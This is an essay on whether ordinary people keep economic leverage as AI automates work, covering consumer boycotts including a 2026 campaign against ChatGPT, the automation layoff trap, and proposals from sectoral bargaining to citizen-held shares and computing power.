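Successful boycotts have often had an organisation behind them that worked much like a union. When Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began to boycott the city's segregated buses in December 1955, they made up about three quarters of the passengers, and nearly all of them took part. Volunteers ran a car pool to get people to work, and the boycott lasted 381 days. But segregation on the buses was the law as well as the company's practice, and it ended only when the Supreme Court ruled against it.

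When California farm workers went on strike in 1965, grape growers could easily replace them, so their union asked shoppers across the country to stop buying grapes. Most of the growers signed contracts with the union in 1970. The union had more freedom than most because the ban on secondary boycotts did not apply to farm workers. The workers knew what conditions were like and what they wanted changed, and shoppers added the pressure that the workers could not apply alone. Customers of an automated corporation would have to organise without the help of workers inside it.

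### Equal votes, unequal spending

Customers influence a company roughly in proportion to what they spend, unlike voters, who each have one vote. Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, estimated that the highest-income tenth of US households accounted for 49.2 percent of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, the highest share since its figures began in 1989. By that estimate, the average household in that tenth spent nearly nine times as much as the average household outside it.

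The gap may be smaller. The government's Consumer Expenditure Survey puts the top tenth's share of spending at about a quarter, which would mean its households spend about three times as much on average as the rest. Moody's infers spending from data on income and wealth, while the survey relies on what people report and probably misses much of what the rich buy. Even on the lower figure, companies have more reason to please a rich household than an ordinary one.

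In the first boycott above, the objectors accounted for half of the household revenue. If the company's customers resembled the country as a whole, then by Moody's estimate those objectors could be either the richest tenth of households or all the others. If 10 percent of them joined the boycott, that would be about 1.3 million households in the first case and about 12 million in the second, but the company would lose about the same amount either way.

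Poorer households also find it harder to join a boycott. They spend a larger share of their money on rent, food and fuel, which they cannot give up, and the company they object to may be the cheapest place to shop.

If a government cut the transfer payments that people depended on, those people would also have less money to withhold from anyone. They therefore could not use consumer leverage to protect that income, and would have to rely on the vote or on owners who wanted to keep them as customers.

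### The campaign against ChatGPT

Activists began a boycott of OpenAI, called QuitGPT, in January 2026 after public records showed a political donation by the company's president, Greg Brockman, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The organisers also objected to OpenAI's government contracts.

The campaign grew quickly at the end of February. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without certain limits, and the Trump administration responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Sam Altman said the contract included technical safeguards against abuse, but many people did not believe him, and demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March.

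On 28 February the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026) reports that downloads fell by 13 percent and that QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million signatures. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) identifies Claude as the main beneficiary.

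These figures make the boycott look larger than it was. A rise of 295 percent means almost four times as many people deleted the app as on the day before, but that could still be a small fraction of its users. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide. Even if everyone who signed had used the app every day and then left, ChatGPT would have lost only about 1 percent of those users.

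Fortune puts the Pentagon contract at $200 million. If OpenAI received all of it in one year, about 830,000 people paying $20 a month would have to stop paying for that year to offset it. The campaign collected about three times that many signatures, so it could have offset the contract if a third of the signers had cancelled paid subscriptions. But most people use ChatGPT without paying. If one signer in 20 had a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would lose only $30 million a year, plus whatever it earned by showing advertisements to the others.

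Within days Altman said that OpenAI would add wording to the contract against domestic surveillance of Americans. This was a real concession, although OpenAI kept the contract. Customers deserve only part of the credit, because some of OpenAI's staff had objected too. The episode fits King's view that companies respond to embarrassment before they have lost much money. It also shows that while a company still has employees, the effects of their pressure and customers' pressure are hard to separate.

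### How exposed are AI companies?

OpenAI became less dependent on consumers during 2026. At the start of the year, they supplied about 60 percent of its revenue. Later in the year, businesses supplied more than half, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* (2026), and OpenAI's total revenue was running at $40 billion a year, about twice as much as a year earlier. The balance shifted because businesses spent more, not because consumers left in large numbers. A boycott that removed a tenth of consumer revenue would have cut OpenAI's total revenue by 6 percent in January, but by less than 5 percent later in the year.

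Households could do less harm to Anthropic by refusing to buy. The company took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, of which about $3.8 billion came from customers who pay by usage and $789 million, or 17 percent, came from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Some of the subscribers were probably businesses, in which case households supplied less than 17 percent. If a tenth of all subscribers had left, Anthropic would have lost 1.7 percent of its revenue.

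Anthropic's business customers are in a much stronger position to restrain it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year supplied $12 billion, or 74 percent of the company's revenue, in the first half of 2026. On average, each spent about $1 million in those six months, as much as 8,400 people paying $20 a month. A complaint from one of the largest customers would probably worry Anthropic more than a petition would. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, and that many customers could reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

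Business customers will usually use this leverage to get lower prices or better service. They may also ask for things that help the public, such as stronger privacy, if their own customers or staff care about those things. But if these businesses automate too, they will have fewer staff who can ask for such things.

Households have good alternatives if they object to only one AI company. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6 percent of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4 percent Google's Gemini and 5.4 percent Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Someone who leaves ChatGPT can start using another assistant within minutes, but may lose the history that made ChatGPT useful.

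Giving up AI altogether is far more expensive than switching companies. Suppose a freelance translator pays $20 a month for an assistant that brings in an extra $200 of work. If a rival offers one that is just as good, boycotting the first company costs the translator nothing. If every AI company does what the translator objects to, boycotting them all costs the translator $180 a month and the industry $20. More than 60 percent of Americans who use AI say they use it for work, so many people would be in a similar position. Employees may also have no choice about the tools their employer buys.

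Even switching may move less money than customers expect. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so a person who drops Gemini for Claude probably still sends some money to Google. The Tesla buyers had an easier choice because there were several independent carmakers, but they too only moved their money from one company to another. Switching can punish a particular owner, but it puts no pressure on owners as a group, even if they still need households to buy what their companies make.

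People could also pressure the businesses that buy AI, for example by threatening to leave a bank unless it changes supplier. This would be difficult because they rarely know whose model a bank uses and may have no complaint against the bank itself. They may have more success with public bodies, which often have to disclose their contracts and answer to voters. But a government can use its buying power against the limits that consumers want. In February 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, the same refusal that led consumers to download Claude in large numbers.

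## Would the owners still need ordinary customers?

An automated corporation still has to sell what it makes, and people without wages can't buy much. Many people find this reassuring because they expect owners who need customers with money to stop automating before they ruin their own market, or to make sure that people have some other income.

The reassurance is partly right today. US consumer spending has been fairly stable at around 70 percent of output, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and many companies that never deal with the public depend on it indirectly. A chipmaker may sell to a cloud provider that sells to a bank, but most of the bank's customers are households or businesses that serve households. So owners would lose a great deal if household spending collapsed next year, but that doesn't mean any of them would act to prevent it, or that they will always need households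 this much.

### Why no company holds back

Henry Ford's decision to double his workers' pay to $5 a day in 1914 made sense mainly because workers had been quitting so fast that he had to hire several people a year for every job. According to a popular story, he did it so that they could afford his cars, but their purchases could not have covered the cost of the raise. Ford expected to pay out about $10 million more a year. If each of his roughly 14,000 workers had bought a Model T every year for about $500, the company would have taken in only $7 million, before subtracting the cost of building the cars.

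Conversely, a company that lays off workers keeps everything it saves on their wages, while the workers cut their spending mostly at other companies. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites this case and models what happens when every company reasons the same way.

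Suppose ten identical companies share a market. Replacing one worker with AI saves a company $30,000 a year, but the worker then spends $40,000 less on what the ten companies sell. The company that dismissed the worker bears only a tenth of that loss, $4,000, so it comes out $26,000 ahead. If all ten companies dismiss a worker, each saves $30,000 but loses $4,000 in sales for each of the ten dismissals, which leaves it $10,000 worse off. A company that kept its worker while the others didn't would be even worse off, because it would lose $36,000 in sales from the other nine dismissals and save nothing.

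The owners in this example foresee the lost sales and automate anyway. They could promise one another to hold back, but each would gain by breaking the promise. A company with no competitors would bear the whole $40,000 in lost sales and keep the worker, so competition makes the problem worse. A basic income that pays everyone the same amount doesn't help either, because it raises a company's sales equally whether or not the company automates. Of the policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on each automated job fully corrects the incentive. In this example, the tax would have to be $36,000, the part of the lost sales that falls on the other nine companies.

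The trap depends on owners spending little of what they gain, and in the main version of the model they spend none of it in the market. Letting them spend some makes the trap less severe but does not remove it. In the example, even an owner who spent the whole $30,000 saving in that market would not make up for $40,000 in lost sales. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas study a single industry, and owners can spend their gains in other industries, for example by paying another company to build a data centre.

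They describe a vulnerability and do not say that a crisis has begun. The sign of a crisis would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, but US employers laid off fewer people in October 2026 than a year earlier. The argument still refutes the idea that owners will hold back because they all need customers, though whether total demand must then collapse is a separate question.

### Who else can buy

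An economy's output goes to several kinds of buyer:

*output = ordinary households' consumption + owners' consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports*

Investment is what companies spend on things that last, such as factories, chips and data centres. Most of what companies buy from one another and use up in production, such as a bakery's flour, doesn't count separately because the price of the bread already includes it.

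The table shows an invented economy without foreign trade, today and in two possible futures. In both futures, household consumption falls from 70 percent of output to 20 percent.

| | Today | Households poorer | Households richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary households' consumption | $60 | $30 | $90 |
| Owners' consumption | $10 | $30 | $30 |
| Investment | $15 | $180 | $360 |
| Government purchases | $15 | $60 | $120 |
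| Total output | $100 | $300 | $600 |

Companies as a whole sell everything they make in both futures, although ordinary people consume 50% less than today in one and 50% more in the other.

Economies have grown before while household consumption fell as a share of output. American consumer spending fell from about 70 percent of output in 1940 to about half in 1944, while output grew by more than half, because the government was buying ships and aircraft. In China, household consumption fell from nearly half of output in 2000 to little more than a third in 2010, while the economy more than doubled. American workers kept their leverage during the war because factories badly needed labour, a protection that workers in an automated economy would not have.

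The accounts show only that other buyers could replace households. Whether they do depends partly on economic policy. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which workers spend all their income, while capitalists save much of theirs because they like being wealthy. In their example, automation raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent. If the central bank leaves inflation-adjusted interest rates unchanged, output falls by about 7 percent, because workers buy less and companies have little reason to invest. If it keeps everyone employed instead, companies invest heavily and output ends up about 10 percent higher. Workers' consumption drops at first and later rises above its old level.

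Fornaro and Wolf don't predict which will happen, and they note that a central bank may have to accept higher inflation or may run out of room to cut interest rates. They also assume that companies still need workers for more than half of production.

Consumption's share of output can also fall without anyone getting much richer. In one simulation in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), greater automation cuts consumption from 89 to 74 percent of output. The share spent replacing worn-out equipment doubles, from 11 to 22 percent, and total output falls by 12 percent.

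A century ago, Marxist economists argued about whether investment could keep growing without consumers to buy what it eventually produced. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky thought that machines' consumption could replace human consumption, with each year's output used to expand the next year's. Rosa Luxemburg quoted his reasoning and was amazed that he meant it seriously. In *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, Bukharin (1925) complained that Tugan-Baranovsky had avoided the most important question, since a machine that replaces a worker also makes more products.

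Their objection is a good one if owners invest only to eventually sell to the public. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* gives a simple example of how demand could then run out. Machines catch all the fish and pick all the coconuts, so workers earn nothing. Each of the ten owners wants only ten fish and ten coconuts, so total demand is 200 items, however many the machines could supply.

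But rich people often go on accumulating wealth long after they have everything they want to eat. An owner who has no use for more food may still want a second data centre. Trammell writes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the rich also save more than the poor and tend to earn higher returns. In the past, extra tools lost value when there weren't enough workers to use them. If machines could do the workers' part as well, owners would have much more reason to keep investing.

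Ordinary people currently help to pay for that investment through their pensions and bank accounts. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation could continue without workers' savings, a point they call breakaway. Suppose automation requires $30 billion of investment a year, and owners earn $40 billion and save half. Workers' savings have to supply the other $10 billion. If owners' income rises to $70 billion, they save $35 billion and no longer need the workers' money. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can bring breakaway closer even while reducing total output, if it moves enough income from workers to owners.

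### When owners would choose a basic income

Owners who do need household customers might give people money to spend. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, works out which owners would want to do this. He gives all political power to the owners of large companies, whom he calls oligarchs, so any redistribution happens only if it is in their interest.

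People in his model buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities, and take one of each until their money runs out. Anyone can make any good by an old method. For each good, one owner also has a modern method that costs less per unit but requires a fixed number of skilled staff, however much the company sells. The skilled staff cost less per sale as the company gains customers, which gives it increasing returns. Mass production is therefore profitable only for goods that many people can afford.

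The skilled staff are also the middle class, who buy the goods later on the list. When AI replaces them, each company saves on salaries, but everyone is left with an unskilled worker's income. Suppose that income is $12,000 a year and each good sells for $1,000. Skilled workers used to earn $18,000 and buy the first 18 goods. Now everyone buys only the first 12, and the companies that made the other six have no customers. A tax on profits could bring those customers back by paying for a basic income.

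| Tax on profits | Basic income per person | Goods each person buys | After-tax profit per good sold | All owners' profit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 12 | $500 | $6,000 |
| 40% | $3,000 | 15 | $300 | $4,500 |
| 67% | $6,000 | 18 | $167 | $3,000 |

The company that makes the fifteenth good wants the 40 percent tax, because a profit of $300 per customer is better than none. Companies that make necessities want no tax, since they can sell to everyone anyway. Owners as a group lose from any basic income. At 40 percent, they give each person $3,000 and get back only $1,500 in extra profit, because the other half of the new sales revenue covers the cost of making the goods.

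The outcome therefore depends on how owners who want different policies decide between them. If one owner decides, and he makes something that people could not otherwise afford, he chooses a basic income just large enough for everyone to buy it. If the government can't collect enough tax to fund that income, he prefers to restrict AI and keep the skilled jobs. But if owners compete by offering politicians money, the policy that gives owners the highest total profit wins. The makers of necessities then outbid the rest, and the country gets AI with no basic income.

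Saint-Paul finds two circumstances that could change this result. The makers of necessities may oppose AI if they expect public pressure to force heavy redistribution afterwards. Owners of more sophisticated companies may also block AI if they value staying in business for its own sake.

The model leaves out companies that sell machines to one another, and it assumes the owners are too few for their own purchases to support an industry. Both assumptions make ordinary customers more important than they might really be. On the other hand, people in the model still earn wages for unskilled work, which is why the makers of necessities can do without a basic income. If nobody had a wage, even makers of necessities, such as bakers, might want the government to give people money. But they would want other owners to pay for it, because if they paid the whole cost themselves, they would be funding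 the purchases of their own goods.

### When most production is for other buyers

The owners Saint-Paul describes can make money only by selling consumer goods, but Drago and Laine expect powerful people and institutions to have other aims. A government may want territory, for example, and a billionaire may want to settle Mars. Companies would trade land, energy, chips and robots with one another and with governments, because these resources help their owners pursue such aims. Landlords and energy companies would do well, while café chains would close as their customers ran out of money. In the extreme case, much of the economy would consist of companies and governments supplying one another, with nothing reaching a human consumer.

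Mao, in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, imagines how the economy might start to depend less on ordinary customers. In this scenario, companies lay people off, small businesses fail, and new companies build infrastructure for AI. Government stimulus barely keeps consumer markets going while the rest of the economy grows faster. The talk *The Economics of Transformative AI* argues that an economy could run perfectly well "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

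In the richer future in the first table, people have more money but less influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. This could happen even if people's incomes held steady, because companies running AI might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A family might have plenty of entertainment from AI but be unable to afford a house or enough electricity to heat it.

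The AI boom of 2025 gives only limited support to these predictions. US growth that year depended heavily on what companies bought, but the companies building data centres expected to earn the money back from customers, most of whom still served households directly or indirectly. Drago and Laine have shown that an economy without ordinary customers is possible, but not how quickly a country could develop one. Economists' models may not answer that question either. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* criticises them for changing a few numbers while assuming that society's basic structure stays the same.

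### When owners pay for the spending

If people lost their wages but received transfer income, they could keep buying things. Whether this gave them leverage would depend on where the money came from and who could stop the payments.

Suppose a government taxes owners $100 billion a year and gives the money to people with no other income, who spend all of it on the owners' products. Making these products uses $50 billion worth of electricity, land and machine time that the owners could have used for something else.

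| What happens | Tax owners pay | Owners' sales | Cost of production | Owners' overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People spend the money | $100bn | $100bn | $50bn | −$50bn |
| People refuse to spend it | $100bn | $0 | $0 | −$100bn |
| Owners get the payment stopped | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

As in a boycott today, the recipients could punish one company without hurting owners as a group. If they moved $20 billion of their spending from one supermarket chain to another, the second chain's owners would gain the roughly $10 billion in profit that the first chain's owners lost.

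A threat to stop buying altogether seems more serious for as long as the owners have to pay the tax, because it would cost them another $50 billion. But if they can get the payment stopped, they would do better to stop it than to give in, since they would save $50 billion compared with letting the arrangement continue. The recipients would then have nothing to live on. Their position is different from that of striking workers, who withhold something the employer cannot produce without them, because the recipients could withhold only money that the owners had supplied.

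If the owners could not stop the payment, for example because a constitution guaranteed it and courts enforced it, recipients could do the owners some harm by refusing to spend. But recipients have to eat, so they could not refuse for long. Their security would come mainly from the law and their votes. Recipients who owned part of the companies would also be in a stronger position, since some of the income would be theirs by right.

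Companies that sell to benefit recipients can be useful allies, but they don't always prevent cuts. About 42 million Americans received food stamps in 2025, and Walmart reportedly took in about a quarter of food stamp spending. Grocers therefore had an interest in protecting the programme, but in July 2025 Congress cut it by about $187 billion over ten years, or roughly a fifth.

Very cheap production would make owners more willing to pay. If making $100 billion of goods used only $1 billion of resources, the owners would give up very little by letting everyone have the goods. They might keep paying out of decency or to avoid unrest. People could then live well for a long time, but they would depend on the owners' goodwill or fear of a revolt, because threatening to stop buying would still give them little bargaining power.

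### What competition for customers would still do

Companies would compete hard for whatever money people had to spend, and that competition would continue to shape much of what they made. A carmaker that ignored drivers' tastes would still lose sales to its rivals. In the richer future shown in the first table, the industries that serve ordinary households are 50% larger than they are today. Competition could also keep prices low, so even a modest income could buy a lot.

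This is a substantial benefit, but only in the part of the economy that sells to the public. Drivers can choose between two electric cars, but they can't use their spending to send a region's electricity to homes instead of a data centre unless they can outbid the data centre. They also have little influence over a company that makes robots for other companies, or over what its owners ask of the government.

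People may also make fewer of their own choices as customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take on more decisions about what people buy, starting with recommendations. If an assistant chooses a family's groceries, the company that runs the assistant gains some of the influence the family had over the shops.

Competition for customers also does little to protect customers' incomes. In the example of the ten companies, each wants to take sales from the other nine, but each still profits by dismissing workers who buy from all ten.

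## What could replace the leverage that workers lose?

Reformers have proposed many ways to protect people from automation, from stronger unions to a personal share of the country's computing power. Most would raise incomes, but people can have a good income and no leverage. To judge whether a proposal also provides leverage, we can ask whether it lets people withhold something that owners need, whether owners or a government can take it away, and whether it survives full automation, when companies no longer need anybody's work.

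A proposal can fail the first question and still do a great deal of good, as pensions do.

| Proposal | What people could withhold | Who could take it away | After full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide bargaining | Their work | Legislatures and courts | Fails |
| Board seats for workers | Rarely anything, since owners can outvote them | Legislatures | Fails if only employees can fill the seats |
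| AI that assists workers | Their work | Employers who switch to AI that replaces workers | Fails |
| Taxes and transfers | Nothing of their own | Legislatures | Works while voters can defend it |
| Public or individual shares | Votes, if they hold enough of them | Legislatures, or buyers if people can sell | Works |
| Rights over computing power | Computing power | Governments, and whoever holds the chips | Works |
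| Bargaining over data | New or private data | Legislatures and courts | Doubtful |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Nothing, since the AI does the refusing | Whoever trains the AI or writes the law | Works |

### Bargaining with a whole industry

Under American labour law, a union normally bargains with one employer at one workplace. If the union wins limits on AI there, the company has to compete with rivals that have no such limits, and few of those rivals have a union that could negotiate them.

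Under sectoral bargaining, which many European countries use, unions negotiate with a group of employers, and the agreement applies to every workplace in the industry. This could work well for limiting automation. In the earlier example of ten companies, none could safely hold back from automating alone, but an agreement that bound all ten could make them hold back together.

The Center for American Progress's *New Modeling Shows Sectoral Bargaining Could Dramatically Expand Union Coverage* estimates that a switch to industry-wide (sectoral) bargaining would raise the share of American workers with a collective agreement from about 11 to 29 percent, or from 16.5 million people to 42.4 million. About seven in ten workers would still not have an agreement. The think tank's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, published in October 2026, argues that without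 industry-wide bargaining, even high union membership has sometimes failed to protect workers from technological change.

American unions can propose joint talks with several employers but cannot insist on them, so the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* concludes that a national system would need an act of Congress. In November the institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* backed the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill to make organising easier. Rhinehart (2026), in *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*, goes further and suggests requiring the federal labour board to order joint bargaining when workers ask for it, unless an employer can show that it is impossible.

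Individual states can do little about this, because federal law overrides most state rules on private-sector unions. Federal courts have blocked laws in New York and California that extended the powers of state labour boards, according to Mondaq's *Washington Looks To Join The NLRB Trigger Bill Trend* (2026). In *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (November 2026), the Roosevelt Institute asks Congress to lift this restriction for bargaining over AI with several employers at once. Two months earlier, Rhinehart, a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO union federation, had warned against loosening it at all. The restriction also stops hostile states from weakening unions, and Republicans fully control more states than Democrats do. The Roosevelt Institute's exception is narrower than the change she had in mind, but depending on its wording, a state might also use it to restrict bargaining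 over AI.

States have more freedom to set bargaining rules for rideshare drivers, because federal labour law does not treat them as employees. Massachusetts and California have passed sectoral bargaining laws for these drivers, and Illinois became the third state to do so in 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. Under these laws, a union that signs up 5 to 10 percent of drivers gets a list of all of them, and one that signs up 25 to 50 percent can make the companies bargain. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Rideshare Drivers Sign Up For Unionization* (2026) describes how drivers in Massachusetts became the first to certify a union this way in May 2026. Drivers may not keep their new leverage for long, because driverless taxis already compete with them in California and other states.

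A weaker alternative is a standards board, on which workers, employers and officials recommend minimum terms for an industry. Six states and three cities have them, according to the Center for American Progress' *4 things to know about sectoral bargaining*. In *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, Ramamurti suggests something similar for programming, finance and other office work exposed to AI, where unions are rare. But officials usually appoint the members, so an election can change a board's position. After 1938 the US government set up industry committees that raised pay in textiles and other low-wage trades. Within about a decade, politicians had given them up in exchange for a higher national minimum wage.

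In Britain, IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult or even negotiate with their staff about it. It also proposes a levy to fund an account for every worker, which they could spend on union membership, training or legal help. This could sustain workers' organisations where few employers recognise unions. If the levy were based on wages, though, the money would run out as automation advanced.

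These rights have drawbacks. Commonplace's *Breaking AI's Black Box* proposes requiring companies with at least 500 employees to finish consulting their workers before introducing AI that affects pay or conditions. If a system would save a hospital $10 million a year, a six-month consultation would cost it $5 million. The delay is worthwhile only if the staff find a serious fault or win a fairer way to use the system. Industry-wide agreements can also protect insiders, because established companies and their employees may agree on terms that new competitors cannot afford or that make beginners expensive to hire.

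No bargaining law would preserve workers' leverage under full automation, since even an industry-wide strike fails if the industry needs none of the strikers. Workers could still use their leverage while they have it to gain something that lasts. Ramamurti says that Norwegian labour groups have supported automation in return for guarantees about training, wages or a move to another job. Those guarantees would be worth little in an economy without jobs, so a union that expected such an economy might do better to ask for shares.

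### Seats on the board

German companies with more than 500 employees generally have to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Workers get half the seats in companies with more than 2,000 employees, but the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. The shareholders' representatives can therefore win any vote on which they agree.

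In August 1994 Germany stopped requiring worker directors at certain newly founded companies but kept the rule for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded just before the change with those founded just after it, and used limited liability companies, whose rules stayed the same, as a check (NBER, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*). Companies with worker directors had 40 to 50 percent more capital in the long run, contrary to economists' earlier fear that owners would invest less if workers had a say in dividing the proceeds. But wages and the labour share were no higher.

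An earlier version of the study by Jäger and colleagues found that these companies also had more capital per worker, so worker directors evidently did not stop them from buying machines. In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) examined reforms in several countries between the 1960s and the 2010s and found no effect on the wider economy or on relations between workers and managers. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little authority. Another is that workers in these countries already had much informal influence, so the same board seats might achieve more in the United States.

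Worker directors see plans that outsiders would never hear about, although they usually have to keep them confidential. Under German rules, automation would remove even this benefit, because the right to board seats depends on the number of employees. A company that cut its staff from 3,000 to 300 could lose its worker directors altogether. For the requirement to still apply after full automation, the law would have to base it on revenue or computing power and let someone other than employees choose the directors.

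### Keeping workers necessary

Governments could try to steer companies towards AI that assists people, rather than compensate workers for lost leverage. Brynjolfsson argues that assistive AI would also create more wealth. He imagines that Daedalus, the mythical Greek inventor, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots but no modern medicine, because most of the value created since then came from new things. About 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

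Companies may still automate too much from society's point of view. A manager can easily measure the saving from automating one task, whereas inventing a new service means reorganising the business. Companies also don't bear the harm to a town when many people lose their jobs, such as more crime and addiction. If they do automate too much, a government could help by taxing wages less or subsidising tools that make workers more productive.

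Japan has tried the second approach. Ramamurti reports that its subsidy programmes often require companies to retrain or keep staff when they buy automation, and that companies have focused on assistive tools in factories, logistics and elderly care. But Japan's workforce is shrinking, so its employers might have chosen such tools anyway.

Critics doubt that anyone can separate AI that assists workers from AI that replaces them. A coding assistant that doubles an engineer's output could let a company build twice as much or dismiss half its engineers, and the assistant's developer cannot control which the company chooses. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one person's skill often helps another person. London's taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation then let almost any driver find the way, which opened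 the work to more people but made existing drivers easier to replace.

The way developers train AI is another reason for doubt. Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist, writes in his newsletter Data Leverage that much of the field turns records of human work into systems that can produce the same output. An assistant trained on an expert's work may therefore get closer to replacing the expert over time. Steering could delay this, and it may work better with robots or medical devices, which a regulator can inspect one model at a time. But it stops protecting workers' leverage once the machines can do the work without the person they assist.

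### Payments from the government

Taxes and transfers are the simplest way to share the gains from automation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates for the public. If households paid an average of $600 a year through higher prices and each received $600 back, a household that bought half as much AI as the average would gain $300. Taxes on business customers could pay for a larger rebate.

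These payments would survive full automation, since an automated economy would have plenty to tax. But they give people nothing to withhold, which is why Brynjolfsson warned that recipients would struggle to defend them. Hendrycks and his co-authors also fear that redistribution could be "fleeting" if governments later withheld the money.

The law may offer less protection than people expect. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled against a man who had paid into Social Security for 19 years. He lost his pension after the government deported him because he had once belonged to the Communist Party. The court held that workers have no property right to their benefits that would stop Congress from changing them. A constitutional guarantee would be harder to remove, but recipients would still depend on judges to enforce it and on officials to obey the judges.

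### Owning part of the companies

Shares are better protected, because many constitutions require a government that takes property to pay for it. A public wealth fund could own shares in automated corporations for everyone, or the government could give shares directly to citizens. Either way, people's income from the shares would grow if profits grew. Their influence would depend on how many votes came with the shares and who cast them.

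Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founders own ten, with ten votes each, and the other 90 have one vote each. A public fund that owned 30 of the ordinary shares would get 30 percent of the dividends but only about 16 percent of the votes, and the founders would have a majority. The fund would also gain little by threatening to sell, because the company would keep its capital and have a different shareholder. The threat would matter more to a company that needed to raise money by issuing new shares.

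If a fund did have a majority, whoever ran it would control the company. Government-appointed managers usually vote a public fund's shares, as at Norway's oil fund, so citizens have a say only through elections. The government would then run the largest companies as well as writing the laws and collecting the taxes, which could concentrate power further. Citizens could vote their own shares instead, but individual American investors typically vote only about 30 percent of theirs. It might be better to let each citizen assign their votes to a union, a consumer group or another organisation, and switch whenever they were dissatisfied with it. That would spread power, although company managers would probably find it easier to persuade several small voters than one large one.

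Workers' organisations have tried to gain ownership of companies before. In the 1970s Rudolf Meidner, an economist at Sweden's main union federation, proposed that large companies should each year give new shares worth 20 percent of their profits to funds that unions would control. If yearly profits equalled 10 percent of a company's value, the funds would own half of it after about 35 years. Employers campaigned hard against the plan, and parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983. Sweden's unions were among the strongest in the world, but they could not stop a centre-right government from abolishing the funds soon after it took office in 1991.

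Another weakness of individual shares is that people can sell them. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold theirs cheaply. By the late 1990s a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry, partly because later auctions favoured insiders. A government could ban sales, but then the shares would be closer to a pension than to ordinary property.

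Alaska's experience suggests that such an income could be cut even if almost every voter received it. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment by about half, to roughly $1,000. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, but in 2017 Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the dividend depends on the yearly budget, like other spending. Voters then elected a governor who promised full payments, but the legislature still paid less than the old formula required. Much of the withheld money went to public services, so residents did not lose all of it.

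### Owning the computing power

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. They propose that the government give each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to someone else. They want people to have leverage as well as money, and they compare withholding this computing power to workers withholding their labour.

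The proposal leaves the design open, but one version would use chips that run only with a valid digital permit. A citizen would sign a permit for, say, a month, and a company would pay for it. If the citizen refused to renew it, the share of computing power it covered would stand idle.

Suppose keys cover half of a country's computing power, and companies pay 250 million adults $500 billion a year to lease it. Each adult would earn $2,000 a year. If a fifth of them refused to renew their leases, a tenth of the country's computing power would stop. Companies would lose something they need for production, which no consumer boycott of the same size could take from them. Full automation would strengthen the threat, because companies would then do nearly all their work with computers.

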